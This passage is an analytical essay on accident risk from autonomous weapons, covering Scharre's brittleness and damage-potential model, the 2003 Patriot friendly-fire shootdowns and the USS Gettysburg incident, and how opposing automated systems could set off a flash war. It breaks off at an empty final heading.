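# How military analysts think about accidents with autonomous weapons: friendly fire, flash wars and the contrast with misaligned AI

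## How an autonomous weapon fails, and why the damage can spread

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets that no person has individually chosen. Armed forces have had limited versions since at least the 1980s, in air defense systems with an automatic mode for when missiles arrive too fast for a crew to deal with one by one. Plans for wider use have led to a long argument about law and morality. Since the mid-2010s, a group of American defense analysts has worked on the narrower problem of safety, studying how such a weapon goes wrong when nobody intended harm to the people it hits, and how much damage it does before somebody stops it.

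Paul Scharre is the best known of these analysts. He served as a US Army Ranger in Iraq and Afghanistan and later led the Pentagon team that wrote the military's first policy on autonomous weapons, according to an interview he gave to the nonprofit 80,000 Hours. He is now vice president of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a CNAS report, gives the most exact version of his argument, more so than his later book *Army of None* (2018). The report leaves law and ethics aside and assumes a weapon that works properly most of the time. The weapon has no aims of its own, and the danger is that it will do what it was built to do in a situation its builders did not foresee. Researchers in AI alignment worry instead about capable systems that pursue the wrong goals.

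### Degrees of control and the Pentagon's rules

Scharre classifies weapons by what a person can do while the machine is working. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets a person has chosen or approved, which soldiers call having a human "in the loop". A supervised autonomous weapon attacks on its own while a person watches and can stop it (a human "on the loop"). With a fully autonomous weapon, nobody can intervene soon enough, usually because there is no radio link. These categories don't depend on how intelligent the machine is, so even a household thermostat is fully autonomous while its owner is away. Hardware alone doesn't determine the category either. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that some weapons able to run fully autonomously are in service as semi-autonomous ones only because of policy.

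Official US policy does not require a human to stay in the loop, as Scharre told 80,000 Hours, although American officers often say that one must. The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023 as the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It bans no particular weapon, as the official presenting the revision told Breaking Defense (2023) and other reporters.

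Most of the directive concerns testing and approval. Developers must show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask for instructions. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in urgent cases. These rules are meant to make "unintended engagements", the Pentagon's term for force that harms people or damages objects its operators did not mean to attack, rarer and less harmful. The standard is acceptable risk, which the directive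 explicitly distinguishes from the lowest possible risk.

These rules may not survive. On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*. One aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Senator Ruben Gallego's office quoted that phrase when he warned against shorter testing and weaker safeguards. According to Tan, the update was still pending in late July. The deadline passed in early September, but no new text appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 version is still the one to go by.

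The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill would write the review process into law and set up a repository of failures and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes a congressional watchdog's finding in October that the Pentagon does not always closely follow its own AI guidelines in its AI weapons and projects. The Pentagon also wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command in initial operation by October 2027, according to a memo obtained by Vincent (2026) for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

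### Brittleness and damage potential

Scharre expects failures to come from brittleness, meaning that a system works reliably in expected conditions but fails suddenly and badly outside them. An automated system follows its instructions exactly, which makes it dependable but also means it carries on when the instructions no longer fit. In his clearest example, eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, and all their onboard computer systems shut down. The Air Force nearly lost the planes. The engineers knew about the date line, but their tests had not caught its effect on the software.

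More testing helps but has limits. According to figures Scharre cites, rigorous work can in some cases reduce software errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code. The F-35 fighter has over 20 million lines, so even at that rate it would have 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow, Scharre doubts that any amount of care can eliminate the risk of accidents in systems this complex.

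A more sophisticated system can handle more situations, but its operators find it harder to tell where its competence ends. Neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules, make this harder still. In one experiment that Scharre describes, image classifiers identified patterns that people see as static or wavy lines as animals or other objects, with more than 99.6% confidence. Such networks generally perform well, but they make mistakes no human would, so operators can't predict those mistakes from what they know about how a tired soldier goes wrong.

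Scharre turns this into a model of risk. An operator who cannot steer a weapon from moment to moment can control it in two ways, by predicting how it will behave where it is sent and by correcting it when it behaves differently. Scharre calls the loss of that control a failure. The risk of a failure depends on its probability and its consequences. Brittleness and complexity mainly affect the probability. He calls the consequences "damage potential", the harm a failing system can do before a person corrects it or it stops.

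The damage a failing autonomous weapon can do depends partly on how hazardous its task is. A weapon with 2,000-pound bombs is more hazardous than one with a taser, and a weapon that targets people endangers civilians more than one that targets tanks. The damage also depends on how long the failure lasts before it is corrected. A semi-autonomous weapon stops after each attack and waits. A supervised weapon continues until its supervisor has noticed the problem, understood it and acted, and a fully autonomous one continues until its mission ends. Supervision can be worthless if the weapon acts too fast. Scharre compares this to handing a steering wheel to an inattentive passenger in dense highway traffic, which gives only "the illusion of control". The weapon's ammunition and geographic reach limit the total damage it can do.

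Scharre's reasoning implies an upper limit on the number of wrong attacks, though he gives no formula. The limit is whichever is smallest of the ammunition on board, the rate of fire multiplied by the delay before correction, and the number of wrong targets within reach. Suppose a drone carries six missiles and fires one a minute. A supervisor who needs two minutes to stop it limits the loss to about two missiles. If the drone fires one every ten seconds, it will have fired all six before the same supervisor can stop it.

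A person in the loop therefore does not prevent the first failure, and may well approve it, but can refuse to approve the second.

### Four ways to attack a radar

To isolate the effect of autonomy, Scharre compares four weapons, two real and two hypothetical, that all attack enemy radars and could all use the same seeker and targeting software. He supposes that the software has the same fault in each weapon and mistakes friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

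The HARM, a high-speed anti-radiation missile, flies for about four and a half minutes. To use it well, the operator must fire it at a known or likely radar. Its seeker covers only a small area for a short time, so the missile could hit a wrong target only if that target were in the area during that time. If one missile goes astray, the operator can choose not to fire another.

The Harpy is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles in search of a target and then dives into it. It can stay in the air for more than two and a half hours, over thirty times as long as the HARM, and its operators need only a rough idea of where radars might be. If it had the same fault as a HARM, it would have far more time and a much larger area in which to find a wrong target. Each Harpy can destroy only one target, and operators can stop launching more, though they may be unable to recall those already in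 the air.

A reusable drone could hunt radars over an equally wide area but radio each find back to a person, perhaps with an image, and wait for approval before firing. Its damage potential would be about the same as the HARM's. Of the four cases, this one best shows how much human approval of each target limits the damage, because the drone roams as freely as the Harpy and also carries several missiles.

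Without the approval, the drone becomes the most dangerous of the four. It could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles, and Scharre estimates that such an aircraft might stay up for 8 to 24 hours and roam thousands of miles.

The human decision also changes. A person firing a HARM can consider whether the particular radar is in a city, while a person launching a Harpy can only judge whether attacking radars in the region is acceptable in general. Launching a Harpy still requires a decision to use force, because it cannot return. A commander might send a drone that can return on patrol during a crisis, before any fighting. If the drone then correctly identified and attacked an enemy radar, it might start a war without any software error.

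### One flaw in a hundred drones

Weapons of the same type run the same software, so a flaw in one is probably in all of them. Scharre therefore wants militaries to add up the damage potential of every weapon of that type operating at the same time.

Suppose a military sends out 100 drones with six missiles each, and each drone has a 1% chance of firing all six at wrong targets. The expected number of wrong shots is 100 × 1% × 6, or six, whether the drones fail independently or all together. But if they all fail together, the fleet has a 1% chance of firing all 600 missiles at wrong targets, which is almost impossible if they fail independently.

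If failures are independent, there is about a 63% chance that at least one drone fails on a given mission, so the military will soon learn that it has a problem. Large disasters are almost impossible, since the chance of 30 or more wrong shots is roughly one in 300 and the chance of 60 or more is below one in ten million. If instead all the drones share a flaw that is triggered by a condition with a 1% chance of occurring, then 99 missions in 100 pass without a wrong shot and the other one produces 600.

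The second fleet would also have the better record for most of its life, so commanders who judged it by that record would trust it more. Real fleets fall somewhere between these extremes, since drones in different places meet different conditions. The figure of 600 also assumes that nobody can call off the other drones after the first bad reports. An enemy who discovers how to trigger the flaw makes widespread failure more likely, because they would want to trigger it in as many drones as possible.

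Directive 3000.09 deals with the spread of damage only indirectly. Before a weapon enters service, the Department of Defense requires proof that engineers can reprogram it quickly once a fault is found, which would help after the first accident. The approval criteria don't cover how many copies of the weapon will be in use at once.

### What Stanislav Petrov knew

To show why human judgment matters, Scharre told 80,000 Hours about Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel on watch in a bunker outside Moscow one night in September 1983. The satellite warning system reported an American missile launch, then four more. Petrov had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He knew the system was new and that new Soviet technology often failed. He also thought an American first strike with five missiles made no sense. He called the ground radar stations, which had detected no missiles,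 and reported a malfunction. The satellites had picked up sunlight glinting off clouds. Scharre said an automated system in Petrov's place would have done "whatever it was programmed to do".

This incident is a clear example of brittleness, because a sensor met a condition its designers had not allowed for and reported a nuclear attack. It is weaker evidence that people are the safer choice. Petrov later put the odds that the attack was real at about even, and a different officer might have passed the warning on. A simple program could also have applied two of his three reasons, by requiring confirmation from radar and treating a five-missile strike as suspect. The third was his distrust of the equipment, which its designers probably would not have written into a program.

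His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, raised a version of this objection. She said that hard-coded software might well fail where Petrov succeeded, but that language models seem able to take in context, including the stakes and how a real strike would probably unfold. She asked whether they couldn't have judged the situation about as well as he did.

Scharre said that AI systems might be able to warn of a surprise nuclear attack, but asked how reliably they could do it. Nobody has training data for such an attack, and AI systems often do badly outside the range of their training. Engineers also can't test a warning system under the conditions in which it would have to work. They can test a self-driving car on real roads and count its accidents, but they have no equivalent test for a system that puts the probability of an attack at 70%. The system might give reasons for its estimate, but those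 reasons might not reflect how it produced the number.

Rodriguez largely accepted this. The reply is good but limited. Petrov had no experience of surprise attacks either, and no one can measure how often officers like him would get it right. Scharre's point is about what anyone can verify, and it does not establish that a model would do worse. It is also stronger for nuclear warning than for ordinary weapons, as his example of a drone watching a man in a dark alley shows. Engineers can use thousands of photographs to test how well a machine recognizes whether a man is holding a rifle or a rake, and Scharre expects machines to beat people at this. But he would be very cautious about relying on AI to judge whether a man with a rifle is an enemy fighter, because that depends on local habits and on what the man was doing earlier.

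### The case that machines would err less

The best argument for autonomous weapons is that if machines can identify weapons more accurately than people can, perhaps they should do more of the shooting. Soldiers misidentify targets, and some commit atrocities. Scharre cites the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who argued in 2015 that robots could reduce civilian casualties. Scharre adds that autopilots have made flying safer, while human drivers kill more than 30,000 people a year in the United States. He also concedes that an autonomous weapon may be less likely to fail than one under human control.

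He answers that people make different mistakes. One soldier's error can kill many people, but thousands of soldiers along a front are extremely unlikely to make the same error at the same time, whereas copies of one program can.

This argument concerns the worst case, and the drones could still do less harm on average. Suppose that human crews in place of the hundred drones would have fired twelve wrong missiles per mission, scattered at random. The drones, with their expected six, would halve the toll over the long run, but with a 1% chance of 600 in one day. Someone who cares only about total deaths should choose the drones, but someone who thinks that 600 wrong strikes in an afternoon could lose a battle or widen a war has good reason not to.

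Human error is also less scattered than Scharre implies, because a shared incentive can push many people toward the same mistake. He described one such case to 80,000 Hours. In the 1980s, the Soviets built a system called VRYAN to predict an American surprise attack from signs such as the stocks in blood banks. KGB agents earned credit for sending in reports, which led them to submit bogus data.

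A deeper weakness of the precision argument is that it favors good targeting software more than autonomy. Scharre compares autonomous weapons with semi-autonomous ones, but a semi-autonomous drone can have the same sensors and software, plus a person who approves each shot. It is slower, however, and needs a working radio link. The case for removing the person is therefore strongest where an enemy jams communications or attacks too fast for anyone to approve each shot, and Scharre concedes that autonomous weapons may have the advantage there. Elsewhere, the choice depends on whether the person really checks the shots before approving them. Scharre assumes an operator with enough information to make approval more than a formality, but in 2003 Patriot air defense batteries shot down friendly aircraft with trained crews at the controls.

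## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and what they show about human supervision

The Patriot is a US Army air defense system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, its batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it does not fire until an operator authorizes the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it a supervised autonomous weapon. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, writes that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system meant to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and targets are harder to tell apart. He says the Army fielded Patriot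 in 1984 with official guidance that crews should not use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to handle each step, and after crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, the Army came to rely on it.

In 2003 the Patriot batteries' job was to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, they had no assigned role against aircraft. But crews could fire in self-defense at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

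### The Tornado

The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the time of the shootdown as 23:48 Greenwich Mean Time on 22 March, which was 02:48 on 23 March in Kuwait. Other accounts give one of these two dates, but Scharre incorrectly gives 24 March.

The Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles partly by their flight path. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types in use worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have. When the Tornado began its descent, its path matched the criteria, and the crew's screen displayed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, heading straight at them.

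An electronic identification signal should have protected the aircraft. The battery sent an encrypted query and got no answer. The British inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that produced no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used unencrypted codes, but nobody had loaded them into this battery. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was isolated, not that it fired by itself.

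The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired. The Ministry of Defence found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. Scharre says the battery was in a semi-autonomous mode and an operator approved the shot, which fits the British finding that the crew launched the missile. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules of engagement.

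### The F-16 and the F/A-18

On 25 March a Patriot radar locked onto a US Air Force F-16. The pilot mistook the radar for an enemy one and destroyed it with a missile. Nobody died. The soldiers thought they were under Iraqi mortar fire, according to an embedded television reporter whose account appears in the AI Incident Database.

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any further shot, so they had the batteries keep their launchers on standby. A battery could then stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

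On 2 April the system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) explains that such false tracks could appear when Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." In Hawley's account, the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and he either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.

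The interceptor had its own seeker, which switched on as it neared the supposed target. Hawley says the seeker found no missile but did find a nearby Navy F/A-18. Scharre considers this possible but treats the true reason as unknown. According to Riggs's *Blue On Blue* (2004), the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was the only Navy pilot lost in combat in Iraq.

Accounts differ on whether anyone approved this shot. According to a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report cited in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, an operator accepted the Patriot's recommendation to fire without checking it independently. In Hawley's version, nobody approved the shot. Scharre also describes the battery as in an auto-fire mode, but writes a few pages later that humans were in the loop both times. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reported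 that the military's own investigation traced the loss to operators at two Patriot batteries, which could fit either version.

Hawley's account is more likely to be correct. It explains how a vague order led to a launch, and Hawley worked on the Army's follow-up study and discussed the case with the officer who had led its inquiry. Scharre's account does not independently support Hawley's, because Scharre relied partly on correspondence with him.

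### Two errors in eleven shots, or in millions of chances

Scharre and Hawley count two friendly aircraft among 11 Patriot engagements, or 18%. The other nine targets were Iraqi ballistic missiles. Ding adds the F-16 incident and counts three friendly-fire incidents among 12, or 25%. No Patriot fired at the F-16, so two in 11 is the better measure of wrong shots. The tally of 11 also implies that the Tornado was the only target any Patriot engaged as an anti-radiation missile during the war.

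Army investigators called the 18% rate unacceptable, but the same record looks very good when measured against the number of chances for error. The Defense Science Board reported about 60 deployed batteries and 41,000 coalition flights, so batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times (2.46 million if every battery had observed every flight once).

Suppose that a battery had a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal mistake each time it observed a friendly aircraft, and that there were two million independent observations. The chance of no mistakes would be (1 − 1/1,000,000)^2,000,000, or about 14%, leaving an 86% chance of at least one and a 59% chance of two or more. The error rate is invented, and it fits the actual outcome because it makes the expected number of mistakes two. But the example shows that a good test record gives little assurance, because a tester would need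 a million trials, on average, to see one such error.

The errors were probably not independent. Any aircraft with a failed transponder that descended toward a battery at the wrong angle would have faced much the same risk as the Tornado.

The mix of traffic also made each alarm less trustworthy, because there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every Iraqi missile. If the system had mislabeled one friendly flight in 4,500 as a missile, it would have produced about nine false alarms, as many as there were real missiles. The Army had prepared its crews for heavy missile attacks, in which most alarms would be genuine and trusting the computer would make sense, but that trust was dangerous when nearly all the traffic was friendly.

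### Unforeseeable, badly trained or badly built

Scharre explains both shootdowns as "normal accidents", Perrow's term for accidents that are rare but inevitable in certain systems. These systems are complex, so their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one failure spreads before anyone can step in. Perrow therefore thought that people must accept the risks, shut the systems down or radically redesign them.

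The F/A-18 shootdown fits this theory well. Radar interference, an improvised standby rule, a misunderstood order and a passing aircraft combined in a way that would have been hard to predict. The false track itself was less unusual. The reporter quoted in the AI Incident Database described Patriot operators wondering whether the missiles on their screens were real.

The Tornado shootdown is a poor example of an unavoidable accident. Scharre notes that three safeguards failed together: the computer's classification, the identification signal and the human check. The signal had already performed poorly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it. In his 2016 report, Scharre thought the misclassification might not have been preventable. But Ding quotes him as writing that operational testing had already revealed the risk of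 Patriots mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The Army had neither corrected the problem nor taught operators about it.

The accident is hard to call unforeseeable, because testers had already found its central fault. A defender of Perrow could rightly reply that his theory is about combinations, and that nobody predicted a dead transponder, missing codes and missing radio equipment would coincide at one battery. But a working transponder alone would have prevented the shot, according to the British inquiry, and narrower criteria might have done so too.

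High-reliability theory puts more weight on training and culture. Its researchers study organizations that run dangerous technology with few accidents, such as air traffic control centers, nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. These organizations defer to experienced operators, learn from small failures and stay wary when all seems well. Hawley judges that Patriot units did not meet this standard in 2003 or in 2017. After the 1991 war, the Army had reduced the crews' training and assigned less experienced people to them. Its inquiry board later criticized the emphasis on "rote drills" over critical thinking.

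Army researchers blamed much of what happened to the Tornado on automation bias, meaning uncritical trust in what an automated system reports or recommends. The word "bias" is a little unfair to the crew, since the Army had taught them that trust. According to the Ministry of Defence, they were trained to react quickly and engage early, with little training in recognizing false alarms.

Ding doubts that more experienced operators would have done much better, because they would have had so little time and information for overruling the computer. The British inquiry gives some reason to disagree, since the crew probably only needed to wait. But waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real. They could have taken that risk sensibly only if they had known how often the alarm was wrong, which nobody had taught them.

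Poor training also helps explain the F/A-18 shootdown, because the tactical director did not understand what his order would do. The Army's board recommended reprimanding him for failing to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unjust. He believed that the board was judging in hindsight and that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

Ding, a political scientist, argues that the important mistakes happen earlier, when officials and contractors first decide what the software should do. Soldiers usually try it only near the end of development, when changing the basic design costs too much. Engineers call this one-way sequence the waterfall model, and Ding says Raytheon, the Patriot's main contractor, followed it.

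His clearest example comes from the 1991 war, when a Patriot failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The longer the Patriot's computer ran without a restart, the less precisely it tracked incoming missiles. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to leave the computer running long enough for it to matter. More contact with the crews might have corrected that assumption.

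Ding's theory explains the most in the Tornado case. The criteria were too broad for Iraq, and the fault remained even though testing had revealed the danger. The theory does not explain the missing codes, the delayed radio equipment or the failed transponder on a British aircraft.

Ding concedes that the false track behind the loss of the F/A-18 fits Perrow's theory better than his own, though his own still helps explain the loss. Hawley describes the automatic mode as nearly all-or-nothing, with few chances for an operator to influence an engagement. Early trials with soldiers might have exposed the danger of a setting in which readying a launcher makes it fire. But the trials might also have missed that danger, because commanders adopted the standby procedure only after the war had begun.

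The three theories overlap, and Ding allows that conditions for all of them are often present in the same accident, but they imply different remedies. If the Tornado shootdown had been a normal accident in the strict sense, only radically redesigning or abandoning the system could have removed the risk. But the record points to particular faults that the Army could have fixed before the war, even if others would have remained.

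### The human as fail-safe

Scharre accepts that people failed to prevent either shootdown, but he argues that they stopped the errors from multiplying. Operators could see that something had gone wrong and halt the system, whereas the Patriot could not detect that it had hit a friendly aircraft. He thinks a fully autonomous Patriot probably would not have repeated the freak F/A-18 accident, but it might well have met the conditions of the Tornado accident again. The radar lock on the F-16 two days later suggests this, as does the fact that Patriots had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training.

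Hawley is much less confident in supervisors. In his view, a poorly trained crew turns an automated weapon into "a de facto fully automated system". The Pentagon long required "positive human control" over such systems, but he says that in practice having somebody at the console was often enough to satisfy the rule. The general who asked for his study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at watching a machine that almost always works, and when it fails they need time to understand what is happening.

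Hawley and Scharre can both be right, because Hawley mainly explains why crews allow the first wrong shot, while Scharre is concerned with how many follow it. But the events of 2003 support Scharre less directly than he suggests. The people who limited the damage were mostly commanders, who acted after they learned what had been hit. They responded to the Tornado shootdown with the standby rule, which did not prevent the F/A-18 shootdown ten days later. The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense, and no Patriot fired again in that war. The order also left the batteries unable to respond in time to many ballistic missiles, and the coalition was lucky that no more came.

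This kind of control worked because the batteries fired rarely. In a heavy attack, a battery could fire many times before anyone learned what its first interceptor had hit. The control also did not depend on a person approving each shot. If Hawley is right about the F/A-18, the battery fired automatically and commanders could still shut down the other batteries. The Patriot record is therefore better evidence for keeping the power to halt a weapon than for requiring a person to approve every target.

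A more recent case suggests that human approval may add little when the same people identify the target and approve the shot. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two Navy F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit, and the second missile narrowly missed the other jet. The ship's crew had mistaken the jets for enemy anti-ship missiles. The ship's identification system and data link had been failing for weeks, but sailors on watch believed they were working, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

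The captain of USS Gettysburg decided to shoot; the engagement was not automatic. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reported that the Navy's inquiry judged his decision wrong given all the information available to him. Having a human decide did not prevent a second shot about a minute after the first. The strike group's watch captain then gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes, Marine Corps Times reported.

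The Navy's public explanation in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) is about training, teamwork and crew members' failure to challenge mistakes, and does not mention software. Yet a Navy officer told TWZ and other reporters that the identification problem affected ships across the fleet and that the Navy had worked to get the software fixed. Ding's criticism that the earlier inquiries concentrate on crews and neglect developers also applies to this summary.

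The Army changed its procedures after 2003. Crews may now engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, according to an Army manual that Brookings cites. Against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, they may use either manual or automatic mode, and they typically use automatic. But the Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and the interceptor that hit the F/A-18 had been fired at a supposed ballistic missile. Neither crew believed it was firing at an aircraft, so the manual-mode rule would not by itself have saved either plane.

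The Army also began teaching operators to question the computer's classifications and added scenarios like those of 2003 to their training. Hawley welcomed this but noted that the training had not become much longer and that crews still rotated out before they became truly proficient. When the Army tested new Patriot software, the same sorts of errors recurred, particularly when a test departed from its script.

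## How opposing systems could set off a flash war

After the first Patriot shootdown in 2003, commanders had more than a week to change the rules before the second, partly because the batteries were not exchanging fire with automated weapons on the other side. Scharre also worries that a crisis in which both sides have such weapons could lead to a "flash war", an idea that comes from a stock market crash. In a flash war, opposing automated systems start or escalate a conflict by reacting to each other faster than people can intervene.

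### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

That afternoon the Dow Jones Industrial Average plunged within minutes to almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, below the previous day's close. It regained most of the sudden loss within half an hour.

Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint explanation that September. A mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000 stock index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm was set to keep its sales at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell in fractions of a second, first bought many of the contracts and then began selling them, largely to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's algorithm sold faster. In one 14-second stretch, the high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts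 but added only about 200 to their holdings. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped futures trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

The cause is still disputed. The exchange's owner objected that the fund's orders made up less than 9% of trading while the algorithm was running. Andrei Kirilenko and other economists concluded from the transaction records that high-frequency traders did not start the crash but made it worse. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large sell orders he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year, but some economists doubt his orders could have caused the crash.

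The evidence for feedback between the programs is stronger than the evidence for what triggered the crash. If Sarao did contribute, deception partly caused the crash, which makes it a closer parallel to war.

US exchanges now halt all stock trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. Separate limits pause trading in a single stock if its price moves too far from its recent average. The market-wide halts took effect four times in March 2020.

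### From trading programs to weapons

Militaries keep their algorithms secret for good reason. An enemy who knows a weapon's rules can more easily feed it false data or exploit its predictable behavior, two of the dangers that Scharre says an enemy adds. But secrecy also prevents each side from testing its weapons against the other's real ones before they meet.

Two programs that are harmless separately can produce absurd results when they react to each other. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon used software to price the same biology textbook. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the competitor's, to be slightly cheaper. The other charged about 1.27 times the first seller's price. Each round of changes therefore raised both prices by about 27%, and one copy reached more than $23 million before anyone stepped in. The biologist Michael Eisen, who worked out the two rules, found that the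 prices changed only about once a day, so the sellers had plenty of time to intervene, but they weren't watching.

The same arithmetic applies to weapons. Suppose each side answers an attack with *r* times as many shots as it has just received. After *n* replies, the latest volley is *r*ⁿ times the size of the first. If *r* is 1.2, one shot grows into a volley of about 237 after 30 replies. If *r* is 0.8, the exchange dies out after about five shots in all. The speed of the replies determines how many occur before people intervene. If people take five minutes to intervene, there is time for 30 replies at ten seconds each, but none at ten minutes each. A flash war therefore requires fast replies, rules that make each reply larger than the last, and enough ammunition on both sides to keep going.

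War also has no authority that can make both sides stop at once. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that there is no good equivalent of a circuit breaker and no way to call a timeout. The futures exchange stopped every trader at the same time, so nobody lost by pausing. A military could build a pause into its own weapons, but an enemy that kept firing could destroy them while they were paused.

Fear of being slower could push both sides to remove people from decisions. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, has asked how the United States would respond if its competitors used machines that made faster but worse decisions. Scharre thinks militaries might feel forced to match that speed even if it made them uncomfortable, and he knows of no practical way to limit the speed of war. Both sides might prefer to keep people in charge, but neither can easily check whether the other has done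 so.

This pressure has limits. Scharre says that in most military revolutions, finding the best use for a technology matters more than having it first. A fast system gives no advantage if it wastes its missiles on decoys. The pressure is strongest where seconds decide the outcome, as in missile defense, and much weaker where a commander has time to look again.

### A drone on patrol

Suppose two countries dispute a strait, and one of them sends armed autonomous drones to patrol it. The drones are allowed to fire at any radar that locks onto them, because a lock often comes just before a missile launch. The other country's coastal battery locks its targeting radar onto a drone to warn it away, as its crew has often done with piloted aircraft. The drone destroys the radar and kills the crew.

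Nothing has malfunctioned. The target was valid under the drone's rules, but no leader meant to attack the other country's territory. The neighboring batteries switch to automatic mode and start shooting at the remaining drones. They must lock onto the drones with radar to fire, which makes each battery a valid target too. The exchange could continue until one side runs out of missiles or radars.

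A pilot might also have fired, but Scharre points out that commanders can give people ambiguous guidance, such as to defend themselves without starting a war, and trust them to interpret it. He is not confident that AI systems would understand the consequences the same way.

The leaders find out minutes later. One government has dead soldiers, and the other says it was an accident, which is also what it would say after a deliberate attack. Scharre makes this point about the Soviet false alarm of 1983. Moscow could have used its hotline to ask whether the United States had launched missiles, but it could not have trusted a denial. The drones' owner could offer its software as proof, but that would show the enemy how to defeat the drones.

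### The Cuban Missile Crisis with autonomous ships

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who presented the Pentagon's 2023 directive to reporters, has imagined the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis with autonomous ships. In the real crisis, the US Navy set up a "quarantine" line to stop Soviet ships from taking weapons to Cuba. President Kennedy tracked individual ships and let a Soviet tanker, the *Bucharest*, through.

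Autonomous ships with orders to fire on anything that crossed the line could have made the American threat more credible, since no captain could lose his nerve. But the threat would have worked only if Soviet leaders believed the ships would fire and nobody would call them off. They could not have inspected the software to find out. If they had guessed wrong and sent a ship across, the fleet might have fired even though Kennedy wanted to let it pass.

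Frank Sauer, a German political scientist, sees a more general danger. He and the physicist Jürgen Altmann argued in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017) that such weapons make crises less stable. When opposing swarms operate close together, each has to react at once to signs of an attack, because a swarm that waits may be destroyed. A misread signal could then start the shooting. This danger exists even if nobody has made a threat, but only if the weapons are too valuable to lose. A country with thousands of cheap drones could accept losing some of them in a first attack.

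On October 27, during the real crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's permission, killing the pilot. As with the drone in the strait, no leader had wanted the shot fired. Kennedy and his advisers had earlier agreed to answer such an attack by bombing the missile site responsible, but he decided to wait. Because the response still required a decision, the crisis did not escalate. This suggests that automation would do the most harm in the response, so an autonomous weapon that fires first by mistake is less dangerous than a pair of systems that also return fire automatically.

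### Has anything like this happened?

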